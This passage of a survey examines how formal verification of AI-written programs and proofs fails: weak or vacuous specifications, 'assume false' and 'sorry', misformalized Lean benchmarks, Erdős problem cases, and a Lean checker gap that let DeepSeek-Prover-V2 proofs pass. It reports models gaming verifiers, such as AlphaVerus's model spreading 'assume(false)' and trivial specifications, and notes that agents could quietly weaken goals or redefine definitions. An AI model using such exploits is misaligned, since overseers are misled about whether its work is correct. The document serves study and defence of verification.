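  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> m >= a[i]
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

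The "requires" line is the precondition, which here is that the input list is not empty (|a| is its length). The two "ensures" lines are the postcondition. The result must be in the list, and no number in the list may be larger. The "invariant" lines help the verifier prove the postcondition. The verifier checks that they hold before the first pass through the loop, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition when the loop ends. It uses an automatic solver for these checks. Verus works in much the same way. In Lean, the programmer states the theorem that the output meets the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition, and writes a proof for the kernel to check.

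### Three wrong functions that verify

The first flaw is a postcondition that is too weak. This version has lost the second "ensures" line:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
}
```

One program returns the first number in a list, so for the list 3, 5 it returns 3. The newsletter Computer Things gives a more extreme example, a "provably correct" function called inc that subtracts 1. Its only specification is its type, which requires it to take an integer and return an integer.

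The second flaw is a precondition that no input meets:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |a| && 0 <= j < |a| ==> a[i] != a[j]
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> m >= a[i]
{
  m := a[0] - 1;
}
```

The programmer wanted to exclude lists with duplicates but forgot to say that i and j must differ. When both are 0, the new line requires the first number to differ from itself. No list meets this, so the postcondition holds vacuously and the verifier accepts a function whose answer is wrong for every list. Verified code can't call the function because it would have to prove the precondition first, but unverified code can call it and will get the wrong answer.

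The third flaw is a statement that the verifier takes on trust:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> m >= a[i]
{
  m := 0;
  assume false;
}
```

The "assume" statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, and assuming "false" lets it prove anything, including the postcondition. Programmers use such statements to postpone a difficult step while they work on the rest of a proof. Verus has the same statement, and Lean has a placeholder called "sorry". The specification in this third version is correct, and the fault is in any checking setup that counts the function as verified despite the "assume". A later section covers the related problem of unproved axioms in mathematical proofs.

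### Models that write the specification too

Language models had very little Verus code to learn from in 2024, so Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, had Llama 3.1 70B translate Dafny programs into Verus. The model wrote the specification, the code and the proof. Translations that passed the verifier became examples in the model's prompt in the next round, so the system could improve without changing the model's weights.

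Aggarwal and colleagues ran this process on 100 programs with the verifier as the only filter. The process kept every program the verifier accepted and showed it to the model again. At first the model, which had not been asked to find loopholes, used "assume(false)" in a single program. That program verified and became an example, and soon the model was using the statement in all its programs. After the researchers banned the statement, the model left gaps in its specifications, wrote trivial ones, or used a rare debugging feature that permits infinite loops.

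The full system has three filters:

- A text search rejects programs with "assume(false)", trivial preconditions, or a marker that exempts a function from verification.
- A language model compares each translation with the Dafny original, several times over, and the system rejects the translation if enough of the comparisons find a mismatch.
- An "exploit model" sees only the specification and tries to satisfy it with trivial code, such as a function that returns an empty array. If that code verifies, the system discards the translation.

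With the filters, AlphaVerus produced 247 accepted translations from 562 Dafny programs. Aggarwal and colleagues then used these as examples for a different task, in which people had written the specifications and the model wrote only the code and proof. The model solved 33% of 85 functions with the examples and 12% without them.

The filters still missed errors, including one in the paper's appendix, among its examples of successful translation. The Dafny function starts at 0. At each step n, it subtracts n if the previous value is greater than n and otherwise adds n, which gives 0, 1, 3, 6, 2. The Verus translation has the postcondition that the result equals n(n + 1)/2, which gives 0, 1, 3, 6, 10. The prompt included an instruction not to change the specification. The translated specification describes a different function, although it isn't loose, since it allows exactly one output for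 each input. A test on the inputs 0 to 3 would not have revealed the mistake.

Stronger models also write incomplete specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests models on writing Verus specifications for programming problems. In one problem, the two numbers in each pair must have no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that they are not both even, which allows 3 and 6. In another, the program must find the rectangle with the best ratio of perimeter to area, and the same model's specification accepted any valid rectangle. In the paper's examples of bad preconditions, the models left out conditions that the problem guarantees for its input, so the preconditions admitted too much, unlike the empty one above. This mistake is safer because the proof of a correct program then fails and somebody notices.

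### Specifications the model cannot change

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models a fixed specification and had them write only the code and the proof. They tested nine models on several thousand tasks. Together the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if any model solved it.

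A script searched each answer for ways around the verifier, such as "assume" and "sorry", and the set-up prevented models from replacing a postcondition with "true". Bursuc and colleagues had also expected a subtler trick, in which a model opens a comment in one part of its answer and closes it in a later part to comment out the specification in between, but no model did this.

They then inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source of problems. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations by language models, which had translated many of the specifications between the three languages. About a quarter of the inspected successes therefore solved a different problem from the intended one. The inspection found no cheating beyond what the script had already caught, but the models did give trivial solutions when weak specifications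 allowed them.

Weak specifications may also inflate success rates. Bursuc and colleagues report one set of 4,006 Lean tasks separately because its specifications, which a language model wrote without human checking, allow trivial solutions more often. Of these tasks, 42% were solved by at least one model, compared with 27% of the other Lean tasks. The two sets also contain different problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

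Specifications written by people can be just as bad. *CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark of 161 programming problems with reference specifications that people wrote in Lean. The model first writes its own specification from the English description and proves it equivalent to the reference, then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one of the 161 problems.

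In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with three AI agents and found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 cases the error was a mistake in using Lean. The most common such mistake, in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". In the Max function, this would turn "if i is a position in the list, then m is at least a[i]" into "i is a position in the list, and m is at least a[i]". The second version has to hold for every number i, so no program could satisfy it.

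The agents often produced a verified program anyway:

| Agent | Programs proved to meet the reference | Reference sound | Reference faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 104 | 70 | 34 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 105 | 72 | 33 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 53 | 24 |

For each agent, about a third of the verified programs met a faulty specification. These programs may still be correct, because a correct program also meets a specification that is merely too loose. But the completed proofs did not reveal the faults. Attempts to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications, and agents more often completed a proof despite a fault when the error made the specification weaker. Synthesis tools also fail to detect loose specifications.

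The agents' specifications seem to have been better than the human ones. In Claude's first run, 10 of its 161 specifications had a bug, and after general guidance only 2 did. But Claude also judged the specifications. Sosso and colleagues inspected its verdicts and found them reliable, while CLEVER's developers reviewed only the findings about their own benchmark.

### Testing a specification

A tester can check a specification against outputs that are known to be right or wrong. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, do this for 189 Lean problems, for which models write the code, the specification and the proof. One problem is to remove the element at a given position from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and position 2 (counting from 0), the correct output is 1, 2, 4, 5. The reference postcondition has three parts, and the test suite has a wrong output for each:

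- 1, 2, 4 has the wrong length.
- 2, 2, 4, 5 changes an element before the gap.
- 1, 2, 4, 4 has a wrong element after it.

A specification that omits one of the three parts will accept one of these outputs. Ye and colleagues made such tests by mutation, slightly changing a correct test to make it wrong. The median problem has 5 correct tests and 12 wrong ones. The suite also includes forbidden inputs, such as position 5 in this list.

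They call a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs, and complete if it accepts all of them. With P and Q for the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ for the model's, the definitions are:

| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | P → P′ | P′ → P |
| Postcondition | P ∧ Q′ → Q | P ∧ Q → Q′ |

The implications for preconditions run in the opposite direction because a function that handles fewer inputs is easier to write. If a model requires the position to be less than the length minus 1, its precondition is unsound, because a program could then mishandle the last element. By these definitions, a postcondition that is too weak and a precondition that no input can meet are both unsound. A postcondition that no output can meet is sound but incomplete.

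The evaluation first tries to prove these relationships. If it cannot, it uses the tests, which are weaker evidence. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3% of problems, correct code for 72.6%, and proofs for only 4.9%. Agents in 2026 are far better at proofs, so bad specifications now account for more of the remaining risk.

Dafny allows a more direct test. When one function calls another, the verifier uses only the called function's specification, not its code. Suppose a test calls Max on the list 3, 5 and asserts that the result is 5. The verifier can prove this from the full specification but not from the weak one, which also allows 3, so the test fails even if the code is correct. With the empty precondition, the verifier rejects the call. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) applies tests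 of this kind to specifications that models wrote for 110 programs. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that wrongly allowed results below −1. The program verified, but the tests exposed the error.

Whole programs can also be used to test a specification. A specification should accept a known-good implementation, and if it accepts none, it is probably contradictory. It should also reject known-bad ones, which AlphaVerus's exploit model can generate automatically. Sosso and colleagues recommend a known-good implementation for each specification because of a flaw in CLEVER's equivalence test, which treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy each. Two specifications that no program satisfies therefore pass the test, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

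Automatic testing finds only some of the faults. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of CLEVER's 161 specifications, while earlier work they cite, which tested the specifications on generated inputs, flagged 18. They suggest combining such tests with review by language models.

Human review is slow and can miss errors, as half of CLEVER's specifications turned out to be faulty after people had curated them. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how a researcher used Claude Code to formalize one of his own papers in Lean. More than 60% of the resulting code consisted of definitions, and Lean can't check whether a definition means what its writer intended. In rare cases, the agent misunderstood a concept without causing an error message, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and later relied on them. The researcher trusted the theorems but thought he would need an arduous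 audit to be certain of the definitions.

### A verified program with two defects

A correct specification can also cover only part of the program. In early 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the C compression library zlib. The agents wrote the code, the proofs and apparently the theorems. Slides from Lean (2026) state that an AI converted zlib and "proved the code correct". One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

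In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that the code would not look verified, then had Claude attack it with fuzzers, programs that run software on many altered inputs. Sixteen fuzzers made over 105 million runs in about 19 hours and found two defects.

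The first was a denial of service. A ZIP file's header gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip's archive parser requested that much memory without checking it against the file's size. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program. No theorems covered the parser, so no specification ruled this out.

The second was a heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. It was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed a read of up to n bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this too, and so could a five-line Lean program unrelated to lean-zip. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up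 to that time, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

Some readers objected that the post's title was misleading, because every proof had held. They are right that the proofs held: the post says both defects lay outside what the proofs covered, and fixing them would not change the theorems. The overflow is in the runtime, not the kernel, so it doesn't show that Lean accepted a false theorem. But people who use lean-zip run the parser and the runtime along with the verified functions, and a crafted file can crash the program through a defect in either the parser or the runtime. "Proved the code correct" is therefore a misleading description of the whole program.

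The theorem alone would also hold for a compressor and a decompressor that both return their input unchanged. It covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would supply some other file. The project proved further properties, including some of the compression format and its checksums, so these limits may not apply to the project as a whole.

The post presents the absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code as the remarkable result. This is good evidence for Lean as a programming language but weaker evidence for the theorems, since the unverified parser had no memory errors of its own either. In an assessment quoted in the post, Claude credits Lean's type system. The theorem is about whether the output is correct, while the fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors. If the decompressor had returned the wrong bytes without an error, most of the 105 million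 runs would probably not have shown it.

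## Machine proofs of the wrong theorem

An attacker can look for crashes in a verified program by running it on odd inputs, but a theorem doesn't run, so once a kernel has accepted its proof, the main thing left to check is the statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes five steps behind a typical AI benchmark score: somebody poses a problem in ordinary language, a person or a language model translates it into Lean, an AI prover writes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and a script counts the successes. The kernel can't catch a mistake in the translation. A formal statement whose meaning differs from the informal claim it stands for is usually called a misformalization.

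### How translations go wrong

The examples below are Lean statements without their proofs. Variables and hypotheses are in brackets, followed by the claim. All but the last are simplified from benchmarks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited.

In one competition problem, every two of 997 points in a plane are joined by a line segment, and the midpoint of each segment is coloured red. The task is to prove that there are at least 1991 red points.

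```
theorem red (p : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ) :
  (midpoints p).card ≥ 1991
```

Here p gives each point its position, and "card" counts the midpoints. The statement doesn't require the points to be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false and no prover can prove it.

Another problem is about an endless word in two letters that repeats itself, with N as its shortest period.

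```
theorem word (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (N : ℕ) (h₀ : 2 < N)
  (h₁ : Function.Periodic W N)
  (h₂ : ∀ M < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W M) : ...
```

The hypothesis h₁ means that shifting the word by N places leaves it unchanged, and h₂ means that no smaller shift does. But a shift of 0 is smaller and leaves every word unchanged, so no word satisfies h₂ and the theorem holds vacuously, whatever claim replaces the dots. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives this contradiction without addressing the actual problem. The benchmark, CombiBench, has since corrected both statements.

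A translation can also drop part of a problem. A question from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the three sides of a triangle, and for the cases in which equality holds.

```
theorem imo (a b c : ℝ) (h₁ : a < b + c)
  (h₂ : b < a + c) (h₃ : c < a + b) :
  0 ≤ a^2*b*(a-b) + b^2*c*(b-c) + c^2*a*(c-a)
```

Only the inequality is left. A prover can solve this without ever considering when equality holds.

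The remaining errors come from Lean's arithmetic. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the library supplies a default where ordinary mathematics has no answer. In the natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 is 0. The next problem is to find on which of six days t² − 12t + 180 equals 160, and the answer is day 2.

```
theorem day (t : ℕ) (h : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) :
  t^2 - 12*t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2
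```

On day 2, Lean computes 4 − 24 as 0 and gets 180, so the statement is false. Division works similarly. Dividing by zero gives 0, which makes the following claim provable, with 0 as the witness, although no real number has a reciprocal of zero:

```
theorem reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0
```

These defaults don't make Lean inconsistent, because the library's theorems about division assume a nonzero divisor where necessary. They cause trouble when a translator forgets that condition. Even if the statement is still true, its proof can become longer. In *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, one participant struggled with a school equation containing nested fractions because the proof had to handle every case in which a denominator is zero. In the same thread, Joseph Myers explains how he avoids this problem when translating Olympiad problems. If a hypothesis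 contains a division, he adds the hypothesis that the divisor isn't zero, and if the claim contains one, he requires a proof that the divisor isn't zero.

The effect of an omission depends on where it occurs in the theorem. Omitting a hypothesis makes the theorem cover more cases, so it becomes harder to prove or false. Omitting part of the claim makes the theorem easier to prove. Omitting a condition inside a hypothesis can make the hypothesis impossible to meet, as with the zero shift. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list missing hypotheses among the errors that make a statement weaker and easier, but that is right only for omissions from the claim.

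One of their main examples also seems to be mistaken. A textbook exercise about linear maps assumes that a certain vector space has finite dimension, and they call this assumption, which the Lean version omits, essential. But the exercise only needs every subspace to have a complement, which is true in any vector space given the axiom of choice, and Lean's library accepts that axiom. The Lean version is therefore a true and more general theorem, and proving it would also solve the exercise.

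### A proof by contradiction that nobody wanted

The best-documented case of a prover succeeding because of a misformalization is mathd_algebra_275, a problem in the miniF2F benchmark. The problem is to find the value of (11^(1/4))^(6x+2), given that (11^(1/4))^(3x−3) = 1/5. The answer is 121/25. In one widely used Lean version, 1/4 is a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. The base is then 11⁰ = 1, and every power of 1 is 1, so the hypothesis becomes 1 = 1/5.

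Thomas Zhu reported in Rute's thread that the developers of Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had overlooked this. Kimina-Prover failed to solve the problem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 derived a contradiction from the hypothesis and concluded the result from that. Zhu suspected that DeepSeek's model had learned to recognize and exploit such errors during training, which rewarded it for accepted proofs.

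The proof alone cannot show whether Zhu's suspicion is correct. He says that one standard simplification command, applied to the hypothesis, exposes the contradiction, so a prover that routinely tries such commands would find it without having learned anything about flawed statements. Testing his suspicion would require comparing how often the model finds contradictions before and after the training.

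### Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

Problem 124 starts with some different whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. All the powers of each number, starting with 1, go into one list, which for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from this list, with each entry used at most once.

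On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, announced on the Lean forum that Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean "all by itself". Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle, considered the Lean statement a faithful formalization. Within an hour, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the statement was right, since there seemed to be an issue with Google DeepMind's formal version. He also asked for a check that nobody had already solved the problem.

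The proof is very short and rests on a known result, Brown's criterion. If the list is sorted by size and no entry is more than 1 above the sum of all the entries before it, then every whole number is a sum of entries. When the next entry is x, the powers of each chosen number d already passed are 1, d, d² and so on up to the last one below x, and they add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the chosen numbers is at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

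Bloom confirmed that the proof and the formalization were correct for a version of the problem that Erdős had asked in at least one source. But Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked a harder version in a 1996 paper. It leaves out the low powers of each number, including 1, and requires that the chosen numbers have no common factor. For 3, 4 and 7 without the three 1s, the same calculation guarantees x − 4 instead of x − 1, and the argument fails. The condition on common factors is also necessary. The numbers 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the condition on the fractions, but without the 1s every sum of their powers is a multiple of 3.

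Terence Tao, a mathematician who follows AI work on these problems closely, wrote that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. The two papers that omit it are problem collections from 1997. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case differently, as a misformalization that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. The accounts by Bloom and Tao are more convincing, because Bloom compared the formal statement with Erdős's own texts and found that it matched one of them. The flaw was therefore in the informal problem, and even a faithful formalization would have reproduced it. Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind and miswrote it, but he also noted that the 1996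 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which suggests that its authors had overlooked it. If Erdős meant to ask the easier question, Aristotle solved the problem he intended. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits Alexeev and Aristotle for the easier one.

### Erdős problem 728

For problem 728, people repaired the statement before the AI solved it. Erdős asked how large the gap k = a + b − n can be if a!·b! divides n!·k!. As he stated it, the problem has trivial solutions. If b = n, then k = a, so a!·b! equals n!·k! and k can be as large as anyone likes.

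Tao writes that participants on the problem website reconstructed the intended version only a few months before the solution. Sothanaphan (2025), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, gives one condition that excludes the worthless solutions: a and b must both be at most (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε > 0, which the choice b = n violates. (The write-up is dated January 2025, which must be a mistake for 2026.) Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle and, after feedback on a first attempt, obtained a Lean proof that fits the reconstructed problem. Its solutions have the form n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, with k much smaller than m, so both a and b are close to n/2.

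Sothanaphan's main theorem, as printed, lacks this condition. It states that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many triples a, b, n that satisfy the divisibility and have a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Setting b = n and taking a to be any whole number between the two bounds proves this in two lines. Sothanaphan points out that the AI's construction meets a much stronger condition than the theorem states. The printed theorem is trivial, so readers have to look at the construction to see what the AI achieved.

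Tao thinks the faulty original statement helps explain why there was so little earlier literature on the problem. He later added that the proof's methods closely resemble those of a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance, who has since shown that his 2014 methods also solve Problem 728.

### The 2026 benchmark audit

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks for Lean provers. Because other groups have copied, translated and corrected these benchmarks, the audit covers 13 variants with 10,318 problems in total. A program goes through each formal statement and runs several kinds of check:

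- It looks for concrete values, such as integers from −10 to 10, that satisfy the hypotheses but not the claim. One such case proves that the statement is false.
- It tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, much like the vacuity tests that hardware engineers use.
- It flags every axiom that the benchmark's writers added.
- Wherever it finds a division or a subtraction of natural numbers, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor isn't zero or that the result isn't negative. If it can't, it issues a warning.

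The program produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, which may turn out to be harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count 398 as certified, meaning that a machine can verify the defect. (One sentence in the paper gives 399.)

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| FormalMath, selected subset | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
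| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244 to 488 each | 37 to 193 each | 0 to 13 each |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The table counts copies of the same problem separately, so one bad statement in miniF2F can appear several times, and the totals are not error rates. Maintenance has reduced the number of defects, though. An early version of one miniF2F repository has 13 certified defects, a later one has 6, and the version that the company Harmonic corrected has none.

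Half of the certified defects, 199, are axioms in DeepSeek's ProverBench. Some of these axioms lead to contradictions. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3, and the benchmark states this as an axiom about every linear function of the same type. Eric Wieser showed in Rute's thread that this is contradictory, since the axiom also applies to the function that is always 0. Other axioms are true. The audit's example of an unsound axiom is that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1. This is true because the left side exceeds the right by 1/(1 + a), which is positive. Adding such an axiom is bad practice, but it doesn't make the problem impossible or vacuous. The other 199 certified defects are firmer evidence. They amount to about 2% of the problems, copies included, and the program can't find errors that require an understanding of the mathematics.

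The warnings are less reliable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 of the ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 42 to be real issues. They also report that a language model cut ProverBench's warnings from 427 to 277 without losing any confirmed issue. But that count includes 187 warnings about division by zero, while the main table lists only 81.

Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified defects, repaired the statements by hand, and gave both versions to two small provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After the repairs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In ProofNet, by contrast, repairing the weakened statements lowered pass rates. The two kinds of error can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible overall score doesn't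 show that the statements are sound.

Even a low rate of flawed formal statements can distort a prover's results, especially when the problems are hard. Suppose that 2 in 100 formal statements of open problems have a flaw that makes them easy, and that a prover can solve 1 in 100 of the others. Out of 1,000 problems, it will solve about 20 flawed ones and 10 sound ones, so two thirds of its successes will be proofs of the wrong theorem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) poses 68 open Erdős problems in Lean, and a prover may either prove or disprove each statement. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems. If one of those two statements were flawed, it would account for half of the score, so it helps that Bloom, who knows the sources, selected the problems himself.

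Provers are therefore also useful for finding errors in formal statements, and a suspiciously short proof of an open problem is a good reason to reread the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite Alexeev's work on formalizing Erdős problems, in which AI systems revealed that problem 56 was missing a hypothesis and that problem 480 had a condition on m that should have been on n.

### Language models as reviewers of statements

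The audit's program can't tell whether a statement means what the problem's author intended, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tested language models as reviewers. They collected 92 problems whose errors people had already identified. For each problem, a model answered six separate questions, one for each kind of error, such as a missing condition or a wrong definition. These are the results for models with extended reasoning:

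| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 68.1% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.30 | 0.85 | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 54.6% |

Recall is the share of real errors that the model reported, and precision is the share of its reports that were right. Claude found almost nine in ten errors, but seven in ten of its reports were wrong. The figures imply that roughly 80 to 90 of the 552 questions involved a real error. A reviewer who always answered "no error" would have found none of them but would have had an accuracy of about 84%, higher than any of the models.

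The models did best on wrong definitions and missing or incorrect conditions, and worst on errors in the translation itself, such as contradictory premises. However, the instructions told a model to answer "no" if the statement contained a different kind of error from the one asked about, so spotting a real error but putting it in the wrong category counted as a false alarm. Precision may therefore be higher than the table suggests for someone who only wants to know whether a statement needs another look.

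Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the models as a first screen, with people making the final decision. Sosso and colleagues, discussed in the last section, trusted Claude's verdicts on CLEVER's specifications more than these numbers justify. Their model was newer, and it was working on proofs that two specifications were equivalent, which may have drawn its attention to the differences between them.

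### When the model changes the goal

In the cases so far, a person or a separate translation step set the theorem statement before the prover started. An AI agent that can edit the whole Lean file can also pass the check by replacing the theorem with an easier one. The kernel will still accept the proof, because it does not compare the theorem with the original.

The recorded cases with programs come from AlphaVerus. Its model wrote trivial specifications and, in one accepted translation, specified a different function, though that may have been accidental. Bursuc and colleagues ruled out both problems by fixing the specification in advance.

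Mathematicians have begun to take similar precautions. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reposts Tao's account of how he and others worked on Erdős problem 367. Gemini Deepthink proved an identity that the solution needed, Tao turned the proof into a more elementary one by hand, and Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize it in Lean. Alexeev wrote the final formal statement himself, "to guard against AI exploits". The whole formalization took two to three hours, so this precaution took little time.

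A sound comparison with a trusted copy has to cover the theorem's statement and every definition it depends on. ProverBench and CombiBench, for example, put auxiliary definitions above some of their theorems. In the problem about 997 points, an agent could leave the theorem unchanged and redefine "midpoints" to return a fixed set of 2,000 points.

Checking the axioms doesn't reveal a weakened goal either. A package on Reservoir, Lean's package index, contains a disproof of one form of Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof has no gaps and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. But its documentation states that the theorem is weaker than the corresponding problem in a Lean benchmark, which requires the number of pairs to grow at least as fast as n to a fixed power above 1. The weaker goal was a deliberate choice that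 allowed a more elementary proof. If an agent had made the same substitution without mentioning it, the list of axioms would have been the same.

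## Proofs accepted through gaps in the checking set-up

The proofs in the previous section were valid, and only their statements were wrong. A checking set-up can also accept a proof that the kernel has never seen, or one that depends on something the kernel doesn't check. In Lean, a model's text usually becomes an "accepted" proof in this way:

1. The model writes a file with the theorem and its proof. Most proofs consist of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "do the arithmetic".
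2. Lean's front end reads the file, runs the tactics and assembles a complete proof in the much simpler language of the kernel.
3. The kernel checks this proof. If it is valid, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the list of definitions and theorems that later proofs may use.
4. Lean prints messages along the way, including errors and a warning for any theorem whose proof contains the placeholder "sorry".
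5. A script reads the messages, sometimes also lists the axioms the theorem depends on, and decides whether to accept the proof.
6. In training, reward code turns the script's decision into a reward for the model.

The kernel does only step 3. A fault in step 2, 4 or 5 can let the set-up accept an attempt without a valid proof, and in training, step 6 then reinforces whatever led to the acceptance.

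### Thirteen extra problems

On 30 April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model for writing Lean proofs, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, tested both on PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from a North American mathematics competition for undergraduates. The larger model solved 49 problems and the smaller one solved 13 others, for a total of 62.

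Ren and colleagues reported, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", that the small model often used Cardinal.toNat, which converts a cardinal number (the size of a set, which may be infinite) into a whole number. They thought this helped the model with problems about finite sizes, and printed two of its proofs as examples.

The next day, in Zulip Chat Archive's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs relied on a tactic called "apply?" and otherwise proved nothing of substance. People use "apply?" while working on a proof to search the library for lemmas that might help. If no lemma finishes the step, the tactic lists suggestions and fills the gap with a placeholder, so it does not belong in a finished proof.

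One of the two problems is about an n × n table whose entries are all 1 or −1. Any two rows are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their entries in each column add up to 0. Some block of a rows and b columns contains only 1s, and the task is to prove that a × b is at most n. The model's proof notes that a and b are each at most n, rewrites a × b as a cardinal number, and leaves the rest to "apply?". It never uses the orthogonality of the rows, but the claim is false without it. For example, a 2 × 2 table filled with 1s has a × b = 4 and n = 2. The other proof, for a problem about counting pairs of polynomials, restates the answer several times as intermediate claims and never proves it.

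The PutnamBench results were also a warning sign, because they reversed the pattern on the paper's other benchmarks. On those, reasoning first helped the small model, and the large model did better than the small one. On PutnamBench, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved 23 problems when it wrote its proofs directly, but only 11 when it reasoned first. The large model solved 16 when it wrote directly.

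### Why Lean printed no warning

Lean normally reports the placeholder that "apply?" leaves behind. When participants in the thread used the tactic to "prove" a simple false statement in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, they got a warning that the proof uses "sorry". The two printed proofs produced no such warning because they contained a second fault.

Lean sorts types into numbered levels, called universes, to rule out paradoxes such as the set of all sets. Cardinal numbers also belong to a level. The model's proofs used cardinal numbers without specifying their level, and the theorem's statement didn't determine it either. This error alone would have been enough to get a proof rejected.

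Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain how each fault hid the other. The placeholder from "apply?" was of a special kind that the front end also inserts after reporting an error. When the front end finds one, it suppresses further errors, because they often follow from the first. But "apply?" had not reported an error, so when the front end suppressed the universe error, the user saw no error at all. The universe error also stopped the front end before it passed the proof to the kernel. Lean prints the warning about placeholders only at that point, so the warning never appeared either, and Lean did not add the theorem.

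A script that treats the absence of messages from Lean as success accepts such a proof. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the model, wrote in the thread that the previous version's checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new version should use the same mechanism. He had never seen "apply?" in the earlier model's proofs.

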